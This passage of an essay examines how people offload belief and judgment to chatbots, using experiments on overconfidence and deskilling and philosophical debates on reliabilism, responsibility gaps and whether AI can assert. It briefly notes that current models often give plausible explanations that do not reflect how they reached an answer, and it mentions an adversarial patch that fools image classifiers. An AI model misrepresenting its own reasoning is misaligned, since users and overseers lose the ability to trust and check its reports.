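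To separate surrender from reasonable trust, experimenters would need to look at more than final answers. They could ask participants to explain why they believe an answer, which answerability also requires. Someone who can explain why the ball costs 5 cents has not surrendered, even if she first saw the number in the chatbot's answer. Experimenters could also vary how reliable people think the chatbot is. A person who trusts reasonably should defer less to a chatbot with a poor record, while a person who has stopped thinking would defer to it as much as to one with a good record.

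### Beliefs that stay

Accepting an answer to a puzzle may have no lasting effect. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) is about beliefs that people take from a chatbot and then live by. It defines belief offloading as using something outside oneself, intentionally or not, to form, maintain or revise a belief, and sets three conditions for it.

- Uptake: the person comes to believe something at least partly because of how the AI presented or recommended it.
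- Formation: she reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- Integration: the belief persists and keeps guiding what she thinks and does in other situations.

In one of their examples, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, a rather upmarket supermarket. He keeps shopping there and gradually comes to see himself as the sort of person who shops at Waitrose. If he had thought about it, he would have chosen ALDI, which is cheaper. Asking the chatbot to compare prices and quality and then choosing ALDI himself would have been ordinary cognitive offloading.

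A second example has higher stakes. A user asks a chatbot only for help wording a message to her partner about the partner's behaviour, and the chatbot adds that the behaviour was inconsiderate. She then starts an argument, assuming that her partner doesn't respect her, and this assumption affects how she sees the rest of the relationship.

Guingrich and colleagues classify belief offloading in four ways. It can be intentional, as when someone asks a chatbot for its verdict, or unintentional, as with the partner. It can be assisted, with the user questioning and refining what the chatbot proposes, or automated, with the user adopting a finished conclusion. It is basic when the belief comes directly from the AI, and non-basic when it rests on an earlier belief that did. For example, if a chatbot persuades someone that a certain newspaper is reliable, any belief she later accepts because it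 appeared there is non-basic. The effects may stay local to one belief or spread through a network of related ones. They contrast belief offloading with delegation, in which the AI does the research and the person still decides what to believe.

The paper is conceptual and reports no data. Guingrich and colleagues introduce all three conditions as necessary, but then say that the first two may be enough. The conditions also fit much ordinary testimony. Morris, the traveller in Chicago, took a passer-by's word for where the tower was, acted on it, and may have remembered it for years. Guingrich and colleagues answer that an AI generates a claim rather than just passing on a belief that someone already holds. The two sources do differ in this way, but that doesn't make the hearer depend more on one than on the other.

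Still, the puzzle experiments leave out the third condition, integration. Shaw and Nave recorded what people typed in a single session, and someone who types a chatbot's answer may have forgotten it by the evening. For the charity writer, uptake and formation are clear enough if she believed the 12%. Integration would mean that she later tells a worried caller that relapses are uncommon, or leaves the illness out of a campaign, without remembering where she got the idea. By then, correcting the web page would not change her belief.

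### Do people notice the change in themselves?

Early research on search engines suggested that people may not know when they are relying on a tool, which makes it harder for them to decide when to check it. In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) ran nine experiments and found that people who had just searched online for explanations rated their own ability to explain unrelated things more highly. They concluded that people mistake access to information for their own understanding.

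Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, reproduced the effect in four experiments. People who only saw a list of search results with short previews before reading an explanation were as confident as people who had searched themselves. A simpler explanation for the effect may be that glimpsing the text beforehand makes it feel familiar, and readers mistake that familiarity for knowledge. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, a replication with 117 participants, found no sign of a related effect that psychologists had reported, in which hard trivia questions automatically bring the internet to mind.

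People misjudge how well they do when they use chatbots. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each one. They solved 12.98 on average, more than the 9.45 an earlier sample had solved unaided, but thought they had solved 16.5. People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately.

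Other answers in the same study suggest that participants did not mistake the chatbot's abilities for their own. Before the test, they estimated that they could solve 11.64 of the problems without AI, and afterwards they estimated 11.61. They did overrate ChatGPT, which they thought would have solved 17.74 problems alone when it averaged 13.65. So they may have overestimated their scores mostly because they overrated the tool. That mistake is easier to correct than a confused sense of one's own knowledge, since people can look up a chatbot's error rate.

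The first study had no control group of its own. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, describes a second study of 452 participants that included one and offered a bonus for estimating one's score correctly. People with AI again scored higher and again overestimated their scores. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per problem, and often just pasted in the question and accepted the reply. This is more direct evidence than a final answer that people stopped judging for themselves, although some may have checked the reply silently.

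People may also fail to notice when practising with AI leaves them less able to work without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites research in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did worse in a later exam without it, and did not recognise the decline. This risk varies between people. The same paper cites a field experiment in which access to a language model improved consultants' creative performance, particularly among those who monitored and adjusted their own thinking. The design of a chatbot may matter too. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared three ways for students to work with a language model. Students judged their own understanding most accurately when the system had them write explanations for their future selves, which also took more work.

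People also seem to underestimate how readily they turn to AI. For *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 2,691 participants. One group predicted whether they would use a chatbot for various small tasks, and another group did the tasks and could choose to use one. The first group predicted they would use it for 33% of the tasks, but the second used it for 47%. Some used it to add 27 and 56. People expected AI to save them 56 seconds per task, but it saved about 8, and on the easiest tasks it took 10 seconds longer than working alone. Those who had to use AI for two tasks then chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for those who had started without it. Because different people made the predictions and did the tasks, the study can only show that people misjudged themselves as a group, not that any particular person did.

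### At work and at school

Laboratory participants have little reason to care about the answers, and people may be more careful in their jobs. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used AI at work. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own skills reported more. According to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025), the workers thought critically mainly to make sure their work was good. Lee and colleagues add that AI shifted the workers' thinking towards verifying information, fitting the AI's response into their work, and overseeing the task.

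This survey result fits Shaw and Nave's finding that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. But the survey relies on what people remember doing, and such reports can be poor guides to behaviour. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), what students said about their AI skills did not predict how they used a language model during a science task or how well they did on it.

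Survey findings also conflict on whether frequent users think less critically. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) calls the question open and cites a study by Gerlich that links frequent use of AI tools to weaker critical thinking. But *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) reports six studies in which people who were most critical of AI output used AI more often, verified more, and caught more errors. Both findings are correlations, and both could be true. Gerlich looked at critical thinking in general, while the six studies looked at how people handle AI, and heavy users may have learned where it fails.

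The best evidence of a change over time comes from records of students' work in ALEKS, an online mathematics program. FutureEd describes a study that compared the time students spent on two types of problem. Students can easily paste a word problem into a chatbot, but for a graphing problem they would have to upload a screenshot and then redraw the graph by hand. Until ChatGPT came out, the times for the two types had risen and fallen together. By late 2025, the time per word problem had fallen by 31% among high school students and 27% among college students, from about four minutes to less than three, while the time per graphing problem had barely changed. Fifth graders showed essentially no change on either type. The researchers think some students now spend only seconds on a word problem because AI solves it for them.

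The comparison with graphing problems rules out the most obvious alternative explanations, such as a general loss of interest in mathematics after the pandemic, but it does not show what the students would have learned from the missing minute. Barcaui tested learning directly in a trial with 120 undergraduates. Those who studied a topic with ChatGPT remembered less on a surprise test 45 days later than those who used traditional methods.

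The closest thing to long-term evidence about professionals involves an AI that doesn't write text. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of this research, includes a study of endoscopists who began using AI to spot polyps. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from before the change with 648 from after it, all done without AI, and the doctors' detection rate was lower in the later group. This was an observational study in a single specialty, and something else may have changed in the meantime. It also measured the doctors' skill, not whether they checked the AI's results, but the two are connected because a doctor who can no longer find polyps unaided can't notice when the AI misses one.

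### Not checking and not answering for it

There is fairly strong evidence that people accept plausible errors from AI that they could have caught, at least in short tasks with little at stake. The school records suggest that AI has reduced effort outside the laboratory too. But none of this shows that people think the errors are someone else's responsibility, because a person can fail to check an answer and still accept blame for the mistake.

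Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as a tendency to defer "judgment, effort, and responsibility" to an AI, but they also describe it as adopting the AI's judgment as one's own. These are nearly opposite attitudes towards a wrong answer. Someone who has deferred responsibility will blame the chatbot, while someone who has adopted its judgment will defend the answer and should accept criticism if it proves wrong. The experiments measured whether people followed the chatbot, but not whom they held responsible for mistakes.

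The confidence ratings do not settle this. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked people how confident they were about "your answer", those with AI gave high ratings, which suggests they saw the answer as their own. But people can also be confident in an answer the way they are confident in a train timetable, without thinking they would have to defend it.

People check more when a mistake costs them 10 cents, but this shows that they care about losing the money, not that they feel responsible for the mistake. Marcoccia and colleagues point to older research in which people relied less on automated aids when others held them accountable for accuracy. That finding is useful to an employer, but it doesn't show that people feel responsible either, since someone can respond to a threat of blame without thinking she deserves any.

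Researchers could test this by showing participants their mistakes and asking them to explain. A participant who says "The chatbot said so" might be giving a reason that others can judge, like the charity writer's admission that she had nothing to go on except the chatbot's paragraph. But the participant might instead mean that the question should go to the chatbot. That would be rejecting the question, like answering "I have no pockets" in Anscombe's example.

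## Is it irresponsible to rely on an AI that is usually right?

Shaw and Nave grant that deferring to a better system can be the best choice, and an influential theory of justification supports this view. Reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's examples include perception, memory and good reasoning. A woman with good eyesight is justified in believing there is a cup on the table even if she knows nothing about retinas.

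By the same standard, a person who gets her beliefs from an accurate language model can be justified without understanding the subject or the model. The model doesn't have to understand anything either, any more than a thermometer does. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) take roughly this view in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, where they hold that an AI system's outputs can be justified as long as the system reliably tracks the truth.

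Philosophers disagree about how much authority reliability gives an AI, according to Marinov's summary in *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* (2026). Majszak and Sartori think people could trust a sufficiently reliable system much as they trust a human expert. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine credit such a system with only partial expertise, because they think full expertise requires understanding.

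Reliabilism is a theory of justified belief, though, and a person can form a justified belief irresponsibly. Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether two drugs are safe to take together. One chose her chatbot after reading an independent test in which it answered 95% of such questions correctly. The other installed the first app he saw, which happens to run on the same model. Their beliefs come from the same process, so they are equally justified under a simple version of reliabilism. But he was careless and would have believed an unreliable model just as readily.

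It is also hard to say which process should be judged for reliability. A model may be right about most medical questions but often wrong about rare illnesses. Someone who asks it about a rare illness is using a reliable process if we describe the process as asking a medical question, but an unreliable one if we describe it as asking about a rare illness. Philosophers call this the generality problem. In practice, a user needs to know how accurate the model is on questions like hers.

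### When checking makes things worse

Checking every answer can produce lower accuracy than relying on the model. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and gets 95% of them right, which leaves 500 errors. A user reviews all the answers and corrects 60% of the errors, gaining 300 right answers. But she also changes some right answers to wrong ones. If she does this to 2% of the right answers, she loses 190 and accuracy rises to 96.1%, but at 5% she loses 475 and accuracy falls to 93.25%.

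She breaks even if she spoils 300 of the 9,500 right answers, or about 3.2%, because she also corrects 300 wrong ones. More generally, let a be the model's accuracy, c the share of its errors that she corrects, and s the share of its right answers that she spoils. Accuracy after checking is a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c, so checking raises accuracy only if s is less than c(1 − a)/a.

| Model's accuracy | Break-even share of right answers spoiled, if the user corrects 60% of errors |
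|---|---|
| 80% | 15% |
| 90% | 6.7% |
| 95% | 3.2% |
| 99% | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.06% |

Second-guessing a model is less likely to help as the model improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly change. A user who improved the answers of a model that was right 80% of the time may worsen those of one that is right 99% of the time, even if her judgment is as good as before.

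This is a strong argument against overruling a good model on a hunch, but a weak one against looking things up. If the charity writer had checked figures like the chatbot's relapse rate against a patient registry, she would have corrected nearly every error and almost never replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the mistakes of the user who spoils 5% of right answers only send patients to appointments they don't need, while the errors she corrects would have led patients to skip appointments they do need. Her checking lowers accuracy, but the patients are probably better off. The calculation leaves out the time she spends checking and anything she learns from it. And it takes the 95% for granted, although somebody had to compare the model's answers with correct ones to get that number.

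### Having reasons of one's own

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, agrees with Goldman that knowledge requires reliable processes but argues that people also need reflective justification, the ability to access and evaluate the reasons for a belief. In one of Hila's examples, a person can accept that transfinite numbers exist because she trusts the proof, but she can justify the belief herself only if she understands its steps.

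Nobody can reason from evidence about everything. Structural engineers rely on equations that other people worked out, and commuters rely on the engineers when they cross a bridge. Hila therefore gives each person a duty to reason from evidence in their area of professional responsibility and, elsewhere, to keep evaluating whether their sources are reliable.

On this account, the commuter does nothing wrong. But an engineer who approved a bridge based only on a language model's answer would be failing in her duty, even if the model were almost always right about bridges. The charity writer is more like the engineer than the commuter, because readers expect the charity to have looked into the matter.

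Hila's larger worry is about institutions. If many people hand over their reasoning to language models, they lose the habit of looking for evidence and the incentive to learn. Errors then pass through organisations where fewer people know enough to recognise them. Hila expects the models' answers to get worse too, because models learn from human writing and people will be doing less of the reasoning behind it.

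That last step assumes that language models pass on knowledge that people have already justified, as Hila describes them. This is now out of date, because AI systems proved many new theorems in 2026. Hila also concedes that the decline might correct itself, because stagnating knowledge would give people a new reason to think for themselves. But somebody would have to notice the stagnation and still know how to do the work.

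Coeckelbergh's objection is about how people change their minds. He compares AI's influence on people like Claire, who grew up with racist beliefs, to a supermarket's layout, which affects what shoppers buy without forbidding anything. But this argument mainly concerns social media, and an accurate chatbot might well help Claire by telling her what the science says.

Even accurate answers can make beliefs harder to revise. Suppose the charity writer gets the correct relapse rate, 21%, from a chatbot, and a new treatment becomes standard two years later. She will realise the figure needs updating if she knows it comes from patients who had the old treatment. But if she has only the number, the news about the treatment gives her no particular reason to doubt it.

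### Understanding, skill and catching errors

A person who relies on AI may lose her understanding of a subject, her skill at a task, or her ability to tell when the AI is wrong. These losses often occur together, but they matter for different reasons.

People can lose understanding and still get everything right. A doctor who prescribes the correct drug on a model's advice helps her patient even if she can't explain why it works. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett argue that scientists who use AI may produce more while understanding less, without noticing. They may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do, believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only the ones that suit AI tools, or mistake the tools' point of view for objectivity. Marchal and colleagues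 cite the paper to support a related concern, that people who rely on similar models will come to frame problems and weigh evidence in similar ways.

Skill can fade even when understanding remains. The endoscopists whose detection rate was lower after they began using AI presumably still knew what a polyp looks like. The loss of skill matters most when the tool is unavailable. Marchal and colleagues also worry that people may get less practice at noticing gaps in their own knowledge and turning them into questions if an AI solves their problems before they have put them into words.

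The ability to catch errors is different because a society doesn't need everyone to have it. Suppose an update lowers a model's accuracy on some topic from 95% to 85%. A reviewer who compares 100 randomly chosen answers with reliable sources will now find about 15 errors instead of about 5, and she can warn everyone else. If nobody does this, users may not notice the drop for a long time, because the answers read as well as before.

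So the reliabilist case for deference depends on some people testing the models rather than deferring to them. An individual who relies on a well-tested model benefits from the testers' work, much as the commuter benefits from the engineer's, and isn't being irresponsible. That could change if the testers began to defer as well. Marchal and colleagues describe how this could happen. AI systems produce more claims than people can check, people turn to other AI systems to check them, and eventually whole fields become too obscure for any human to follow.

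A second model can't replace the human testers just by agreeing with the first. If two models were each wrong 5% of the time and their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only 0.25% of questions. But models learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistake. Marinov therefore treats agreement between models as a clue and says that factual claims need an outside source.

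### Trust requires someone to trust

The arguments so far are about whether people will have true beliefs and be able to keep them. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) asks who takes responsibility for the results when scientists rely on AI. This would be a problem even if the AI were very accurate.

Many philosophers since Hardwig have concluded that science needs trust in a moral sense, because scientists depend on colleagues whose work they can't fully check. Koskinen uses Annette Baier's distinction between trust, which can be betrayed, and reliance, which can only be disappointed. A colleague who invents data betrays her collaborators, whereas a broken thermometer only disappoints its users. On this view, people can properly trust only those who can take responsibility for their actions.

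Scientific instruments used to fit this picture easily. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust its designers, because they do. With many AI systems, nobody has that understanding. Koskinen borrows Paul Humphreys's term "essential epistemic opacity" for processes so fast and complex that no human could know everything relevant to how they reach their results.

Koskinen's example is a small printed patch of psychedelic colours that Tom Brown and colleagues designed to fool image classifiers. When the patch is in a picture, a classifier labels the picture a toaster, almost regardless of what else is there. Researchers don't entirely know why this works, so a scientist who relies on such a classifier can't trust its designers to fully understand its weaknesses.

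One reply is Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's "computational reliabilism", the view that scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if they can show, through validation, past performance and expert knowledge, that it consistently gives reliable results. Koskinen grants that this describes well what scientists do, but objects that it leaves out responsibility altogether.

Koskinen may be asking for too much. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists knew how it relieved pain, and researchers could still take responsibility for what they said about its effects. Similarly, a laboratory that has tested a classifier on 10,000 images can take responsibility for the claim that the classifier labels 95% of similar images correctly.

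The laboratory may still be unable to say why the classifier called a particular shadow a tumour, and Koskinen's argument is stronger on this point. In science, other people must be able to scrutinise the justification for a claim. A scientist may get an idea from a mental process she doesn't understand, but she can't offer that process as evidence. If the only support for a claim is that an opaque system produced it, her colleagues can examine the system's record but not the reasons for the claim.

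### Could the AI be part of the knower?

The question of whether to trust a tool might not arise if the tool were part of its user. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that things outside the head can be part of a mind. In their best-known example, a man named Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he needs to remember in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories.

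The notebook qualifies only if Otto reliably has it at hand, habitually uses it, and can easily find things in it. He must also accept what it contains more or less automatically, usually without scrutiny. Clark and Chalmers also considered requiring that Otto had consciously endorsed the information in the past.

Koskinen discusses Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard, who think that a tool can extend a person as a knower only if she is able to respond when something goes wrong with it. Clark rejects this requirement, arguing that people don't monitor their own memories this way. But he does expect people to be careful when they first learn to use a tool, and developers to be careful when they build one.

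Koskinen doubts that opaque AI in science meets Clark's conditions. Scientists don't automatically accept what these systems produce, and the effort they put into testing and explaining the systems suggests that they shouldn't. Scientific communities don't automatically accept human memory either. Historians, for example, are wary of treating recollections as evidence.

A chatbot on a phone easily meets the theory's conditions of being at hand and easy to use. Some users also accept its answers automatically, as the theory requires, but this is very close to what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. The theory may correctly describe how such a user's mind works without showing that it works well. The chatbot also differs from Otto's notebook. Its answers are often new to the user, so she can't have endorsed them earlier, and its developer can change it overnight.

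Even if Clark's reply works, it gives nobody an excuse. If the chatbot was part of the charity writer's mind, then the 12% was her own mistake, and blaming the chatbot would be no better a defence than blaming her memory.

### A proof that anyone can check

In mathematics, people can accept an AI's result without taking the word of the AI or the company that built it. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026), OpenAI announced a proof about the equations that describe how fluids move. It shows that a fluid starting at rest, with a smooth force acting on it, can reach unbounded speeds within a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof within 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, too many for any person to follow as the work happened.

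OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel confirms that each one follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. Producing and verifying this version took another 17 hours. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, roughly estimates that the same job might have taken 132,800 hours of work by hand.

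The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone with a computer can run the check, so nobody needs to take the company's word for the mathematics. Koskinen's argument allows for this. In a footnote, Koskinen agrees with the philosopher Eamon Duede that scientists can safely use opaque AI to come up with ideas if they justify those ideas without relying on opaque AI. The kernel's check meets that condition because it isn't opaque, even though the agents' search was. An AI also wrote the Lean version, but that doesn't matter because the kernel would have rejected a faulty step from any author.

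Mathematicians still have to trust some things, including that the statement in Lean means what they think it means. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that AI translations into Lean can fail to match the original, and reports that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. This is a good reason not to treat the Lean check as a check of the written argument, but the Lean proof still establishes its own statement. To know what has been proved, mathematicians need to read that statement and the definitions it uses, which is far less work than checking a 166-page paper.

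Most people will never run the check themselves. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified but calls this basically an appeal to authority. Friedman claims to know a result only after studying it and becoming convinced. That standard is demanding, but Friedman is right that someone who only hears that a proof passed is relying on other people. That person is still in an unusually good position, because many strangers, including OpenAI's competitors, can repeat the check and would have good reason to announce a failure.

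The check doesn't help people understand a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede discuss a later AI proof of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. They argue that mathematicians have valued proofs partly because proofs contain ideas that people can grasp, share and build on. If a proof passes the check but nobody can follow it, mathematicians learn that the theorem is true but don't get those ideas. They can still use the check to catch errors. The charity writer could easily understand a relapse rate, but she had no way of telling from the paragraph that hers was wrong.

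### Medicine, law and history

Formal checks also work outside pure mathematics. Cook suggests using them to confirm that a set of security policies is consistent, or that a smart contract (a program that carries out an agreement automatically) limits someone's liability to a certain amount. These checks establish what follows from stated assumptions, but in medicine, law and history, much of the difficulty is finding out whether the assumptions are true.

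A program can confirm that 210 relapses among 1,000 patients is 21%, but not that hospital staff recorded every relapse. In law, software can confirm that a case exists and contains a quoted sentence, but it can't establish by logic alone what a witness saw or whether a court should apply an old precedent to a new kind of contract. For a historian, software can match a quotation against an archive, but a match doesn't explain why a government went to war. These partial checks are useful because they catch some errors with little effort, but a claim can pass all of them and still be false.

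For fields like these, Marchal and colleagues propose that experts test whether AI systems can separate established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. They also want systems to show the evidence for a conclusion, how much weight they gave each piece of conflicting evidence, and what would overturn the conclusion. Current models often produce a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how they reached an answer. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to understand the model, but less so for someone checking a fact. If the chatbot had cited a registry, the charity writer could have looked there, regardless of how the chatbot arrived at the name.

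She would then have been relying on the people who kept the registry, who can explain how they counted. Koskinen thinks science needs this ordinary kind of trust. People can still trust in this way when an AI directs them to such sources, but not when it only gives them the number.

The case for deference also depends on being able to measure how often the AI is right. In medicine, researchers can often do this by comparing a model's predictions with what happened to patients, such as whether they relapsed. Court rulings provide a weaker test, because a model can correctly predict a ruling that was wrong. Historians may agree about the documents and still disagree about why a war began, so no one can establish that a model is right about such questions 95% of the time. If two good models give different explanations, a reader can't use their records on factual questions to decide which to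 believe. She will have to compare their arguments, as she would with two historians.

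## Can a chatbot stand behind what it says?

Readers can ask a historian why she blames one government for a war, and they will think less of her if she has no good answer. A chatbot also gives reasons when asked, often good ones, but it has no career to damage if they are bad. Philosophers disagree about whether that difference matters, and some doubt that a chatbot's sentence is a statement at all. Their answers affect whether anyone can be said to have told the charity writer that the relapse rate was 12%, and who owes an explanation when such a figure is wrong.

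### An elevator that learns

Andreas Matthias drew philosophers' attention to the responsibility gap in 2004. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes one of his examples at length. An elevator in an office tower learns how people move around the building and adjusts itself to cut waiting times. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money.

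People normally excuse someone who neither controlled an event nor could have foreseen it. The manufacturer can claim both excuses, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but not for this delay.

Critics such as Tigard and Köhler reply that this may just be an accident. A gap requires an outcome that somebody should answer for, and sometimes things go wrong without anyone having to answer for them. This seems right about the elevator, which worked as advertised, but it is harder to accept when someone dies. In 2018, Elaine Herzberg was the first person killed in a collision with a self-driving car, which Uber was operating. Some philosophers see a gap there because it isn't clear that either Uber or the human driver could have anticipated the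 collision. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, which counts against their view.

The charity's web page does not fit Matthias's pattern. Nobody could have predicted that the chatbot would produce "12%", but the writer could easily have predicted that it would sometimes get a figure wrong, and she controlled what went on the page. It is harder to say whether anyone told her anything when the figure first appeared on her screen.

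### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that nobody had. Their argument that machines cannot give testimony has four steps:

1. Asserting something is an act, and it commits the speaker to giving reasons for what she asserts.
2. Only someone whom others can hold responsible can take on such a commitment.
3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible.
4. So a machine's output gives no reason for belief unless a person accepts responsibility for it.

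Marsili's *The definition of assertion* describes as influential the view that asserting something means committing oneself to its truth. In the philosopher Robert Brandom's version, speakers commit themselves to what follows from their claims. Someone who says that a pipe is made entirely of copper is committed to its conducting electricity and not being aluminium, and if she can't see this, she doesn't understand what she said.

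A claim can give people reasons to act. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who confidently announces that the house is on fire, but does not know that this is a reason to grab a favourite toy and run. The child has said the sentence without really making the claim. Adults who make claims can expect others to ask how they know. If they get something badly wrong, others may stop consulting them, and professionals may face discipline.

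Sparrow and Flenady base the third step on the broad agreement that machines are not moral agents. They also argue that holding someone responsible makes sense only if one can imagine that person feeling remorse or suffering punishment. People tell remorse from irritation by a person's face and tone of voice, and a machine that looks like a filing cabinet has neither. Sparrow and Flenady admit that this reason is controversial, but say that any other reason for denying that machines are moral agents would also support the step.

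That seems too generous. The psychopath in Shoemaker's example may feel no remorse, but he can still tell a stranger when the last train leaves, and the stranger can demand an explanation if the answer is wrong. The second step needs a reason why machines can't take on the specific duty of defending what they state, but most of the agreement Sparrow and Flenady cite is about blame for harm.

They come closer to what is needed when they note that ChatGPT could report that red things are coloured and not green, but could not stop at a red light or be responsible for failing to. Driverless cars stop at red lights, so the argument has to rest on the claim about responsibility.

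A thermometer looks like a counterexample to the conclusion, because its reading is a good reason to believe that the room is at 19 degrees even though it asserts nothing and can't take responsibility for anything. Sparrow and Flenady answer with another of Brandom's examples, a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A person who hears the squawk can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a photocell that responds to red light. But she is reasoning from the fact that the parrot squawked, so she alone is responsible if her inference is wrong. With a human observer, she could reason from what the observer said, and could challenge the observer if it proved false.

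On their account, people overlook this difference because a designer, manufacturer or regulator has usually vouched for an instrument before anyone reads it. Someone reading a thermometer, for example, is relying on whoever calibrated it but thinks they are relying on the thermometer itself.

This answer saves the argument but weakens its conclusion. Someone who found an unmarked thermometer on a beach could test it in melting ice and boiling water, and would then have good reason to believe its readings. Sparrow and Flenady would say that she had accepted responsibility for it herself. But her reason for belief is the test, and accepting responsibility adds nothing to it. Reliabilists would go further and say that an accurate instrument can justify a belief whether or not anyone has vouched for it. There is still a distinction between having evidence and having someone's word. The charity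 writer didn't have anyone's word, and her evidence was poor because she didn't know how often the chatbot was right about relapse rates.

A person who vouches for a machine takes on a duty that she can't pass back to it. If someone challenges the claim, "the machine said so" might excuse her but would not justify the claim. To justify it, she would have to give grounds for relying on the machine. She doesn't need to understand how it works. It may be enough that she has watched it perform reliably over time and that her peers respect her judgment. Her community can accept her word and later decide that this was a mistake, much as judges revise precedents. For this reason, Sparrow and Flenady think the gap can only be "plastered over".

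They also worry about institutions that hold someone responsible for a machine's claims when that person never vouched for them or could not check them. One of their examples is a military system that only supplies lists of targets, which soldiers then attack as a matter of routine. This raises the same problem as machines that fire weapons, which are the focus of debates about killer robots.

### Something to lose

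Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can assert things only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first condition. Further training for correctness may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that the model would still fail the second.

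According to Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, sanctioning on this account requires that people keep track of how credible the speaker is, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Some chatbots may meet the first two requirements, since people notice how reliable they are and human ratings shape them in training.

The third requirement is the obstacle. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to complaints, but it doesn't seem to make assertions, and pressing the button doesn't punish it. They think a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for a loss of credibility to be bad for it.

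Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, starts from ordinary conversation, where people who give their word are cooperating with their hearers. This cooperation requires what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to consider the other person's goal in the conversation and act accordingly. When one partner in a joint project shows this respect, the other is obliged to return it, because taking the benefit and giving nothing back would be mooching.

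So if chatbots had discursive respect for their users, the users would owe them some in return, but users don't seem to owe them any. Someone who closes a chatbot's tab in mid-reply doesn't owe it the explanation they would owe a friend they walked away from in mid-sentence. Some people do feel they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to gamers who feel uncomfortable when a game rewards cruelty to virtual animals, even though they know the animals aren't real.

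Almotahari accepts that people may learn things from chatbots, but suggests that a chatbot might be an indicator, like a reliable clock, rather than an informant. Greater accuracy would not change this. A very accurate model might transmit knowledge roughly as macaques do with their signals, but not as people do when they give their word.

The argument from closing the tab is shaky. A chatbot trained to be helpful adjusts its replies to what the user is trying to find out, which is much of what discursive respect involves. Perhaps users owe it nothing simply because it can't be hurt. Almotahari similarly suggests that chatbots lack a kind of vulnerability, such as being able to feel small when ignored. If so, this account and Butlin and Viebahn's both require a speaker to have something to lose.

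That is a plausible condition on accountability, because there is little point in blaming or sanctioning something if nothing can be bad for it. It is less plausible as a condition on asserting, because a dying man who no longer cares what anyone thinks of him can still tell his nurse where he hid the money. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that he is still the kind of being that others can sanction, even if he will die before they can do it.

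### Toddlers, calculators and a new category

Williams and Bayne think there are good reasons on both sides. Developers train chatbots to be informative. Chatbots seem to switch between stating, asking and pretending, and users mind a false answer far more than a false sentence in a story they asked for. Chatbots also defend, explain and withdraw their statements much as people do. On the other hand, chatbots may lack understanding, beliefs, intentions, a sense of what their hearers think, or the right relation to the norms of assertion.

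Williams and Bayne treat all of these as matters of degree, and call current chatbots "proto-asserters". They compare the chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She is doing more than making a noise, but she isn't quite telling anyone that she went to the zoo.

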